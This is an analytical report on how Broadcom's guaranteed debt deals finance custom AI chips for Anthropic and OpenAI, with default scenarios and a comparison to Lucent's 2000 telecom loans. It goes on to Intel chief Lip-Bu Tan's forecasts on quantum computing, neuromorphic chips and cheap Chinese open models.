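When Tan warned in Singapore that capital might run short, Broadcom was trying to help two customers, Anthropic and OpenAI, raise more than $90 billion, and perhaps more than $110 billion. About $60 billion was for Anthropic's chips and the rest was for OpenAI's Jalapeno chips. Two weeks later, Blackstone and three banks arranged the money for Anthropic's chips, and Tan said the deal showed that capital was available.

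### The deals and their sizes

In June, Broadcom (2026) announced a platform to fund more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity, with Apollo and Blackstone as its first investors. The first deal, for Anthropic, was worth $35 billion and covered more than one gigawatt.

By August Broadcom wanted much more. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*, reported talks on more than $60 billion of debt for Anthropic and others. SiliconANGLE described a larger plan of $60 billion to $70 billion in senior debt and perhaps another $30 billion in junior debt. Junior lenders are paid only after senior lenders, so they take losses first and charge more for the risk.

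In early October the financing package totaled $60 billion, according to The American Bazaar's *Broadcom lines up $60 billion financing package to fund AI chips* (2026). Press reports split it into about $42 billion of senior debt, which relied on Broadcom's credit, and $18 billion of junior debt. The final total was $63 billion, announced on 26 October in Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Reuters' sources put the senior debt at about $43.5 billion, or 69%, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, which leaves about $19.5 billion of junior debt. The proportions had hardly changed since early October, so this is almost certainly the same deal.

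The August plan of up to $100 billion is harder to match to a particular deal. SiliconANGLE noted that it was unclear which projects the money was for. Broadcom may have planned one large package for several customers and then divided it up.

Reports also differ on the amount for OpenAI. On 8 October, 金融界's *AI基建融资潮再添一例！博通((AVGO.US)为OpenAI芯片项目筹划逾500亿美元融资* (2026) reported that Broadcom was arranging more than $50 billion and that Apollo and Blackstone were among the lenders in talks. Other reports gave figures as low as $30 billion. The higher figure fits OpenAI's plans better. Anthropic's June deal cost at most $35 billion per gigawatt, and at that price the 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeno planned for 2027 would cost up to $46 billion. The lower figure could be a first stage or only the senior debt, since 69% of $50 billion is about $35 billion.

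Anthropic's prospectus includes a further $42 billion that is separate from the senior debt. According to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story on KSL, Broadcom agreed to lend Anthropic up to that amount through notes that can convert into Anthropic shares. Broadcom can also name a financing partner for the notes. They could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion that Anthropic has promised to pay for a five-year lease of TPUs. Adding the notes to the $63 billion would probably count some chips twice, once when a buyer pays Broadcom for them and again when Anthropic pays to use them.

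| Financing | Amount | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for Anthropic, June | $35 billion | signed |
| Chips for Anthropic, October | $63 billion | lenders committed; deliveries from 2027 |
| Notes from Anthropic to Broadcom or a partner | up to $42 billion | agreed; Anthropic expected to sell none before its listing |
| Chips for OpenAI | $30 billion to more than $50 billion | talks reported; no signed deal announced |

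Even the October deal may not have been quite complete. Broadcom named Blackstone as the only provider of the "committed portion" of the junior debt, which suggests there may be another portion nobody had yet promised.

### Who borrows and who owns the chips

A special-purpose vehicle, not Anthropic or Broadcom, borrows the $63 billion. The vehicle is a company set up only for this deal.

1. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley arrange the senior loans to the vehicle, and Blackstone provides junior loans.
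2. The vehicle uses the money to buy XPUs and networking equipment from Broadcom, and becomes their owner.
3. Anthropic leases the equipment from the vehicle and pays rent.
4. The vehicle uses the rent to pay interest and repay its lenders.
5. If the rent stops, the lenders can claim the equipment, and Broadcom covers part of any loss.

The announcement calls the senior loans "first lien" and the junior ones "second lien". A lien is a lender's legal claim on property the borrower has pledged, which here is presumably the chips and the right to collect rent on them. Keeping the chips in a separate company also protects the lenders if Anthropic goes bankrupt, because Anthropic's other creditors generally can't seize equipment it only rents.

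Broadcom is paid when it delivers the chips, rather than collecting rent over five years. In return, it provides a residual guarantee, which it calls "residual value support", equal to the senior part of the debt. The guarantee covers part of the loss if the pledged equipment sells for less than expected. A bank that is unsure what a used TPU will be worth in 2030 can rely on this guarantee.

The June deal has a different kind of guarantee. Broadcom told its regulator that it had agreed to back the customer's lease payments over five years. Its exposure rises as the equipment goes into service, falls as the customer pays rent, and cannot exceed $29 billion. If the customer defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or sell the equipment to reduce what it owes.

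The same filing shows that Apollo took on existing agreements to buy the racks and lease them to the customer. Broadcom would apparently have owned the racks otherwise. The change fits Tan's June statement that Broadcom would sell "chips only", although the company kept much of the risk an owner would have had.

The June guarantee equals 83% of the $35 billion, compared with 69% in October. Lenders seem to have accepted more risk in October, but the comparison is loose because one guarantee covers rent and the other covers the value of the chips. AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026) notes that after the October deal, Broadcom filed a report with its regulator under a heading for financial obligations, including some that companies keep off their balance sheets. Investors who look only at Broadcom's own borrowing would therefore miss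 much of what it might have to pay.

### When the customer stops paying

Suppose a vehicle borrows $10 billion, $7 billion of it senior and $3 billion junior, to buy chips that it leases to a lab for five years. After two years, the rent has repaid $3 billion of the senior debt, leaving $4 billion owed to the senior lenders and $3 billion to the junior lender.

The lab then stops paying. The lenders had expected the chips to be worth $7 billion by this point, enough to repay everyone. But AI companies have been cutting their spending, and the chips sell for only $2 billion.

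The senior lenders take the $2 billion, and Broadcom pays the $2 billion they are still owed. The junior lender gets nothing and loses $3 billion. The table shows how the result changes with the price of the chips.

| Chips sell for | Senior lenders lose | Junior lender loses | Broadcom pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 billion | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| $5 billion | nothing | $2 billion | nothing |
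| $2 billion | nothing | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| nothing | nothing | $3 billion | $4 billion |

The senior lenders are safe in every case as long as Broadcom can pay, so they have in effect lent to Broadcom. The junior lender takes the risk on the lab and its chips.

Broadcom received $10 billion when it delivered the chips. If they cost $5 billion to make, it still has a profit of $3 billion after paying $2 billion on the guarantee, which works like a partial refund. Losing the lab's future orders would probably hurt Broadcom more than this payment.

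The example assumes that the guarantee shrinks as the vehicle repays the senior debt, but Broadcom's announcement gives only the starting amount. If the guarantee stayed at $7 billion, Broadcom would have to pay $5 billion when the chips sold for $2 billion, and the junior lender would lose nothing. Blackstone's risk in the real deal depends heavily on whether the guarantee shrinks.

A lab is most likely to stop paying when demand for AI is weak, which is also when used AI chips are worth least. Lenders call this wrong-way risk. It is worse for custom chips because they have fewer potential buyers. Google is an obvious buyer for Anthropic's TPUs, since it runs its own models on TPUs. OpenAI's Jalapeno chip has no such buyer, so lenders financing it have reason to ask for a larger guarantee or a higher interest rate.

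Anthropic has limited room to miss a payment under its $42 billion arrangement with Broadcom. The prospectus warns that some defaults could make a large part of the lease due immediately and limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. Anthropic has already put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, which should reduce Broadcom's loss if Anthropic defaults.

### Whether the financing is circular

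Critics call financing circular when a supplier gives a customer the money to buy the supplier's own goods. The supplier then reports a sale that was paid for with its own cash. In September Tan denied that Broadcom's financing was circular, arguing that it served existing demand.

The source of the cash supports Tan's position. In both Anthropic deals, outside investors supply the money, and Broadcom pays only if something goes wrong. That is less circular than a chipmaker buying shares in a customer that then spends the money on the chipmaker's products.

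The $42 billion of notes would be harder to defend. If Broadcom bought them with its own money, Anthropic could use the cash to pay rent on Broadcom's chips, and the rent could repay loans that Broadcom had guaranteed. For a while, Broadcom's own money would make the loans look sound. A financing partner buying the notes instead would avoid this problem, at least if Broadcom didn't guarantee the partner too. Anthropic may never need the notes, since it raised $81.3 billion in its listing.

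Tan's argument about demand depends on whether "demand" means wanting chips or ordering them. Labs plainly want more computing power than they can get, but a lab may need financing to order the chips it wants. The Information's headline for Campbell and Pau's article on the June platform, *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, uses the second sense. Tan's argument and the headline can both be accurate, just as mortgages increase the number of houses people buy without creating the wish to own one.

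A fairer test is whether the lab would have bought the same chips without Broadcom's help. Anthropic probably could have bought most of them, since it had $131 billion in cash before its listing and the June and October deals total $98 billion. Paying cash would have left little for its other commitments, so it might have ordered fewer chips or spread the purchases over more years, but it would still have been a very large customer.

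OpenAI has a similar amount of cash, but it expects to burn $40 billion in 2027 and its sales stalled after September. Tan's defence is weaker for OpenAI, because a lender would rely much more on customers the company doesn't yet have.

Even for Anthropic, existing demand removes only part of the risk. Deliveries under the October deal start in 2027, so five-year leases would run until at least 2032. The $125.2 billion lease averages about $25 billion a year, or 37% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic can afford that if its customers stay and its other costs don't grow too fast, but neither Tan nor the lenders can know from this year's demand whether those conditions will hold.

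The critics whom Reuters quoted worried more about concentrated risk than about money circulating between Broadcom and its customers. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co called the financing "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support it. Anthropic warned investors of possible conflicts of interest, because Broadcom both supplies its hardware and helps finance it. A lab that owes its supplier money may find it awkward to switch to a cheaper supplier.

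Moody's, which rates companies' ability to repay debt, considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies. But it warned that the risk would increase if Broadcom did several of these deals in a short time. Broadcom has since come close to that, with two deals in less than five months and a third under discussion.

The two guarantees could total $72.5 billion, more than the $66.7 billion Broadcom owed in May. Paying them in full would take about 16 months of free cash flow at the latest quarter's rate. Broadcom is unlikely to owe the full amount, since the June guarantee falls as Anthropic pays rent and the chips should be worth something. But if Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would also lose the company Tan expects to be its largest XPU customer, so it would have to pay out of a much smaller income. Broadcom warns in its filing that such guarantees could harm its finances and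 make it less flexible.

### The telecom loans of 2000

Investors who worry about supplier financing often point to the telecom boom. In 2000 Lucent, then a leading American maker of telephone equipment, had promised its customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees. Many of these customers were young companies with few subscribers that were building networks with borrowed money.

One of Lucent's customers was Winstar, which connected office buildings to phone and internet services by radio. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend it up to $2 billion, mainly for equipment. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, soon after Lucent refused to advance more money. Other customers also failed, and Lucent had to write off loans just as its orders were falling sharply. Its revenue more than halved between its 2000 and 2002 fiscal years.

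Lucent's loans were worse than Broadcom's guarantees in one important way, because they clearly financed sales without existing demand. An American appeals court found in 2009 that Lucent had made Winstar buy equipment well before Winstar needed it, to increase Lucent's own revenue. No comparable evidence exists about Broadcom, and Anthropic seems to want its chips as soon as it can get them.

Anthropic is also a much stronger company than Winstar was, with billions of dollars in sales and an operating profit before share-based pay. Broadcom makes far more profit than Lucent did, so it could absorb larger losses.

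The amounts are less comforting because Broadcom's guarantees are larger relative to its revenue than Lucent's promises were. Lucent's equaled about a quarter of a year's revenue. Broadcom's two guarantees equal about 60%, even if annual revenue is calculated from its record latest quarter, and an OpenAI deal with similar terms would raise that to about 90%.

Existing demand didn't save the telecom companies either. In 2000, the researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko estimated that American internet traffic was roughly doubling every year. But much of the industry believed it was doubling every three or four months and built networks to match. People kept using more data after the crash, but prices fell and many of the companies that had borrowed to carry it went bankrupt. An equipment maker could have truthfully said in 2000 that its loans served existing demand.

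AI labs could repeat this if AI use keeps growing but token prices fall faster than the labs' costs. Anthropic might then process several times as many tokens in 2030 as it does now and still struggle to pay its rent.

### Nvidia's larger plan

In August, Nvidia announced a plan with Goldman Sachs and others to raise more than $500 billion, about five times the $98 billion of Anthropic's two chip deals. But Broadcom's deals, which also include $50 billion for OpenAI, are slightly larger relative to its sales. They equal five times Broadcom's latest quarterly revenue, while Nvidia's plan equals a little over four times its own.

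Nvidia's GPUs are better collateral than custom chips such as Jalapeno, because a lender can easily find another user for a GPU but not for a custom chip. Other things being equal, Broadcom therefore has to offer more of its own credit to get the same loan. This hidden cost offsets some of the saving that Tan advertises. When Broadcom guarantees a customer's loan, its shareholders take on part of the cost of the customer's chips.

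The companies also differ in how they profit if the customer does well. Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI, so it gains when OpenAI's value rises. A guarantor earns only the profit on the chips and perhaps a fee. The convertible notes would put Broadcom closer to Nvidia's position.

Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was using a massive amount of its balance sheet and that Broadcom was "having to follow suit". If he is right, Broadcom's deals are weaker evidence of a capital shortage than they appear. Car makers offer loans even to buyers who could borrow from a bank, because rival car makers do. Chip makers may likewise be offering financing to compete for customers, and would do so to some extent even if capital were plentiful.

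### What Tan knew and what he stood to gain

Tan was well placed to know what lenders would accept, because Broadcom had been negotiating with them since at least August. The terms they eventually agreed partly support his warning. The senior lenders had first claim on the equipment, and up to $19.5 billion of junior funding would take losses before they did, but Broadcom still gave a guarantee equal to their entire loan. This suggests that the banks were reluctant to lend so much against only Anthropic's rent and the chips.

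Broadcom may have offered a guarantee to make its chips cheaper for Anthropic, rather than because the banks insisted. A guarantee from a strong company lowers the borrower's interest rate. The companies haven't published the rates, which would help show why Broadcom offered it.

The deals also involve the same few lenders. Apollo led the June deal, Blackstone took part in both of Anthropic's deals, and both firms were in talks about financing OpenAI's chips. 金融界 reports that Oracle was also negotiating with Apollo and Goldman Sachs to fund its own chip purchases. Investment firms usually limit how much they lend to one borrower or industry. If the largest firms reach those limits, labs could run short of capital while money remains plentiful elsewhere.

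Tan also had a strong reason to want more lenders. By 3 May Broadcom had signed $128 billion of purchase commitments that it can't cancel, mostly for inventory. About $55 billion of that falls in its 2027 financial year and $73 billion in 2028. Broadcom must pay its suppliers whether or not OpenAI and Anthropic can raise the money for the finished chips, so each bank that agrees to fund those chips reduces Broadcom's risk.

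Two weeks after calling capital perhaps the biggest constraint, Tan said that the $63 billion deal "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth" and that Broadcom was "uniquely positioned to enable it". Both statements can be true, since money can be available to borrowers with Broadcom's backing and scarce for others. But each also suited its audience, which was a bank's clients for the first and Broadcom's shareholders for the second.

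Broadcom can't keep guaranteeing such a large share of the labs' chip financing. At the June price, 20 gigawatts would cost up to $700 billion. Guarantees on 69% of that would total about $480 billion, or nearly nine years of Broadcom's free cash flow at the latest quarter's rate. The guarantees would shrink as the labs paid their rent, so Broadcom would never owe the whole sum at once. But long before Broadcom reached 20 gigawatts, lenders would have to accept much smaller guarantees or rely on the labs' own ability to pay.

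## Lip-Bu Tan's forecast of custom chips, quantum computers and cheaper models

AI labs would need less outside money if computing became cheaper. Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of Intel, spoke on the panel about new kinds of processor and about cheap Chinese models, either of which could have that effect. The cheap models are already on sale, but the quantum computers he forecast will probably do little to lower the cost of AI this decade.

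### What he said about hardware

Lip-Bu Tan said quantum computing could become mainstream in the next three to five years, according to both AsiaOne's *Intel CEO says Chinese frontier AI model adoption has been 'very fast'* (2026) and IT之家. AsiaOne also reports him saying that software would help to use some of the necessary infrastructure efficiently.

He reportedly mentioned XPUs too, but AsiaOne, IT之家 and 龙 do not quote him using the word, so his meaning is uncertain. At Broadcom, an XPU is a custom chip for one customer. Intel has used the term more loosely. In the "XPU vision" it announced in 2020, the X could stand for any processor, and programmers would use one set of tools for all of them.

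The loose meaning fits better with his other speeches that autumn, which were about different processors working together. But he could have meant custom chips. In 2025 Intel set up a business to design chips for outside customers and agreed to make CPUs to Nvidia's requirements.

### Why one data centre needs several kinds of processor

When a company asks an AI agent to fix a software bug, a model running on GPUs or custom chips reads the code and generates a fix to try. A CPU then searches the files, makes the change and runs the tests. The results go back to the model, which generates the next step. While the tests run, those chips run models for other agents, so the data centre needs enough CPUs to keep up with all of them.

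Intel already benefits from this. Martin (2026) reports in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* that Intel's data-centre revenue grew in the third quarter at its fastest rate in 15 years.

Intel is much weaker in the chips that run the models. According to Constellation Research's *Intel to make GPUs; CEO Tan riffs on AI adoption*, Lip-Bu Tan told a Cisco conference that Intel would compete with GPU makers but also work with them, and would concentrate on advanced packaging. A mix of processors suits that plan, since Intel could supply the CPU and join it to another company's accelerator. Intel may also have a more specialised chip coming. According to a September headline linked from 龙's article, a new Intel architecture might run inference on a fifteenth of the power a GPU uses, though the headline doesn't specify which GPU.

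A quantum processor would be even more specialised. It would handle a few problems that suit it, and the other chips would handle everything else.

### Qubits and their errors

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, and until someone reads it, a qubit can be in a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. Two numbers describe the combination, and their squares give the chances of each result. If the numbers are 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1, a reading has a 36% chance of giving 0 and a 64% chance of giving 1.

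Describing three qubits takes eight such numbers, and each further qubit doubles the total. For 98 qubits it is about 3 followed by 29 zeros. Reading 98 qubits yields only 98 ordinary bits, so the machine can't try every answer at once and print the best one. But the numbers can be negative, so a clever program can make wrong answers cancel out and the right one likely. People know how to do this for only some problems. The physicist John Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize, spoke of certain calculations becoming exponentially faster, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum* (2026).

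Qubits are also far more prone to errors than bits. Heat, vibration or a slightly inaccurate control signal can spoil a superposition. If one operation in 1,000 goes wrong, a calculation of 1,000 operations finishes without an error about 37% of the time. A calculation of 10,000 operations finishes without an error about once in 22,000 attempts, and useful calculations may need billions of operations.

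The remedy is to spread the information in one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones and keep checking them for errors. Google showed in December 2024 that this works on its Willow chip, where the error rate roughly halved with each step up in the size of the group of qubits. Google's researchers estimated that if this trend held, a logical qubit that fails once in a million cycles would need 1,457 physical qubits. A million physical qubits would provide fewer than 700 such logical qubits.

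Cooling gets harder as quantum computers grow. Superconducting qubits, one of the most mature kinds, work close to absolute zero, according to EDB's *Singapore researchers partner Qolab to scale quantum tech*. Each qubit needs control signals from outside, and every extra wire carries heat into the refrigerator. Intel's Horse Ridge II chip, announced in 2020, puts some of the control electronics inside the cold part to address this. Other quantum computers trap single charged atoms with electric fields. They don't need such extreme cold but tend to be slower.

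### From cooling in September to mainstream use in October

Lip-Bu Tan was more careful in September, at a conference in Denver held by the software company Splunk. 商傳媒's *英特爾執行長陳立武預測* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says he predicted that quantum chips would become the third main kind of processor, after CPUs and GPUs. He also said that today's machines, which usually have tens or hundreds of qubits, are some way from solving practical problems, and that commercial use might need more than a million qubits. He expected marked progress on cooling in three to five years.

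On the panel a few weeks later, Lip-Bu Tan reportedly said quantum computing would be mainstream in the same three to five years. That is a much bigger claim than his earlier one, since a mainstream technology would need more than progress on cooling. A reporter may have shortened what he said, or he may mean something modest by "mainstream", such as many companies renting time on a quantum computer to experiment, which companies can already do.

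His dates are on the early side, though he has company.

| Who | What they expect or require | When |
|---|---|---|
| US government | a federal quantum system for research | by 2028 |
| Microsoft | commercial quantum computing | 2029 |
| Lip-Bu Tan | mainstream quantum computing | late 2029 to late 2031 |
| Peter DeSantis of Amazon | first small machines with commercial value | about 2031 to 2033 |

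Current quantum computers have far fewer than a million qubits. In November 2025 Singapore arranged to host Helios, a 98-qubit machine that CQT's *Singapore’s National Quantum Office and Quantinuum forge strategic partnership* (2025) calls one of the most advanced quantum computers of the time. To reach a million qubits in five years, engineers would have to multiply that number more than sixfold every year. Universal Quantum, a British company, plans to set up a research centre in Singapore with an initial staff of 25. It also wants to build a processor with up to a million qubits, but *Universal Quantum於新加坡設亞太研發中心 加速量子電腦發展* (葉, 2026) describes this as a long-term goal.

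A million qubits may turn out to be more than necessary. Quantinuum, which makes Helios, got 48 logical qubits out of the machine's 98 by using a lighter form of error correction, although they fail far too often for a long calculation. Estimates of how many qubits are needed also keep falling. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking a common form of encryption would take 20 million qubits, and in 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to less than one million. Better methods could therefore make useful machines possible sooner even if the hardware improves slowly, but mainstream use by 2031 would still require several such unexpected advances.

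### Intel's stake in quantum computing

By the end of October, Intel had agreed to buy Classiq, an Israeli quantum software company. *Intel CEO sees quantum computing as third pillar* (Liang, 2026) connected the purchase with Lip-Bu Tan's view that quantum computing belongs beside CPUs and GPUs. Classiq's software turns a description of what a program should do into a sequence of operations on the qubits. The purchase fits Lip-Bu Tan's panel remark about software, and it limits Intel's risk because the software can prepare programs for other companies' machines.

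Intel may need that protection. Its own quantum chip, Tunnel Falls, had 12 qubits when the company released it to researchers in 2023. Intel can make the chip with much the same equipment as ordinary processors and run it at somewhat higher temperatures than many rival chips. If quantum computers eventually need millions of qubits, experience of mass production could matter more than an early lead, though so far this is only a hope.

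Lip-Bu Tan also has a financial stake in quantum computing. IT之家 reports that in late September he disclosed his venture fund's main quantum investments and said wide use depended on finding the right applications. An investor in quantum companies gains if others expect the technology soon. His warning about a million qubits went against that interest, so it deserves more weight than the forecast he gave in Singapore.

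### What quantum computers could do for AI

Chinese developers have made some of the boldest claims. 于 (2025), in *QPU+GPU”异构计算或将重塑AI生态*, reports on a partnership between the quantum company Turing Quantum and the GPU maker Moore Threads. Turing Quantum says that quantum processors can handle probability calculations too complicated for ordinary chips, while GPUs do the bulk arithmetic and adjust the model. It says the combination could exponentially increase the computing power available to AI and help with generative models and optimisation (finding the best of many possible plans).

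Training a large language model is a poor candidate for such a leap. It consists mostly of simple arithmetic on enormous amounts of data, and loading data into a quantum computer is slow. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023), by Torsten Hoefler, Thomas Häner and Matthias Troyer, compared a hypothetical future quantum computer with a single GPU. It concluded that problems involving a lot of data, including much of machine learning, were unlikely to benefit, and that the best prospects were in chemistry, materials science and code-breaking.

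A promising quantum algorithm can lose its advantage if someone finds a better algorithm for ordinary computers. A quantum algorithm for recommending products seemed exponentially faster than any ordinary one until 2018, when Ewin Tang, then a student, found an ordinary algorithm that removed the exponential gap.

AI might still gain indirectly, because a quantum computer that simulated molecules accurately could produce data for training models that design drugs or batteries. For now, AI hardware helps quantum computing more than the reverse. Superpositions last so briefly, 于 explains, that a GPU has to locate an error and send back a correction within microseconds. *NVIDIA launches NVQLink open architecture to connect GPUs and quantum processors* (Yang, 2025) describes Nvidia's NVQLink, which joins the two kinds of processor closely enough to make this practical. Quantum computers may therefore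 increase demand for GPUs before they replace any.

### The brain-like chip

In December, Peddie (2026) reported on a longer-term plan in *Intel’s Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*. Lip-Bu Tan told the SGLang Summit in San Francisco that he wanted to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new chip architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one (modelled on the brain). A rack of AI equipment draws thousands of times more power than the brain, which runs on about 20 watts.

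In most computers, data travels between memory and processor, and moving it often takes more energy than the arithmetic. A neuromorphic chip keeps memory beside many small processing units, which work only when a signal reaches them. Intel has worked on such chips for years, and its largest neuromorphic machine, Hala Point, simulated up to 1.15 billion very simple neurons in 2024 while drawing at most 2,600 watts. A machine of the same design with as many neurons as a human brain, about 86 billion, would draw about 195,000 watts, nearly 10,000 times as much as the brain. Today's leading models also weren't designed for such chips, so Intel would have to persuade researchers to build different models.

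### Cheap Chinese models

Lip-Bu Tan said that Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM were already "good enough", that their tokens cost less and that their adoption had been "very fast". Deutscher took "good enough" to refer to users on a budget. "I'm a strong believer of open source, that's the best way to drive efficiency," Lip-Bu Tan added. He said the market would decide which models suited which uses.

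Anyone can download these models. A company can run one on its own servers, which avoids sending its data to China, or rent it from whichever data centre charges least. Competition between data centres pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. The models are also designed to be cheap to run. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

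Some evidence supports "very fast". OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models, reported in 2025 that Chinese open models had grown from about 1% of its traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. But its users shop around more than most, and its figures leave out large companies that buy directly from the labs.

Prices can differ greatly between models. Late in 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens sent to its V3.2 model and $0.42 per million received. Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. A task that sends a million tokens and receives 200,000 would have cost $0.36 with V3.2 and $10 with Opus 4.5. Newer models have different prices.

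Whether the cheaper model is good enough depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose Claude succeeds at 90% of such tasks and DeepSeek at 70%. Claude costs $9.64 more per task and prevents one failure in every five tasks, so it is worth the extra money only if a failure costs more than about $48. An engineer paid $15,000 a month earns that in a little over half an hour. It would make sense for a company to use DeepSeek to sort emails and Claude to change its payment system.

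### Better returns for customers, less revenue for labs

The company in the earlier example spends $100,000 a month on tokens for 100 engineers and gets only $75,000 of working time in return. If it had been buying all those tokens from an expensive lab and moved 80% of the work to a model at DeepSeek's relative price, with equally good results, its bill would fall to about $23,000. It would then earn a return of more than 200%, although its engineers would be no more productive than before.

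The expensive lab loses 80% of its revenue from this company, even though it still does the hardest work and the company has no complaints. To recover that revenue, the lab would need the company to send it five times as much hard work.

Cheap tokens would create many more customers who earn a return, which Hock Tan wanted labs to find. But the builders of frontier models would be paid much less, which is awkward for his view that they would get most of AI's lasting value.

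龙 argues that cheap models also threaten investors who bet on the most expensive computing. Investors feared this in January 2025, when the success of a DeepSeek model helped wipe 17%, or almost $600 billion, off Nvidia's market value in a day. Nvidia's sales kept growing because customers used far more AI and labs kept training larger models. Cheap models haven't reduced demand for chips yet, but they could change who buys them.

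That would matter more to Broadcom than to Intel. Open models still need servers with CPUs, so Intel can sell to nearly any company that runs them. Broadcom needs Anthropic and OpenAI in particular to keep charging enough for their models to pay for its custom chips.
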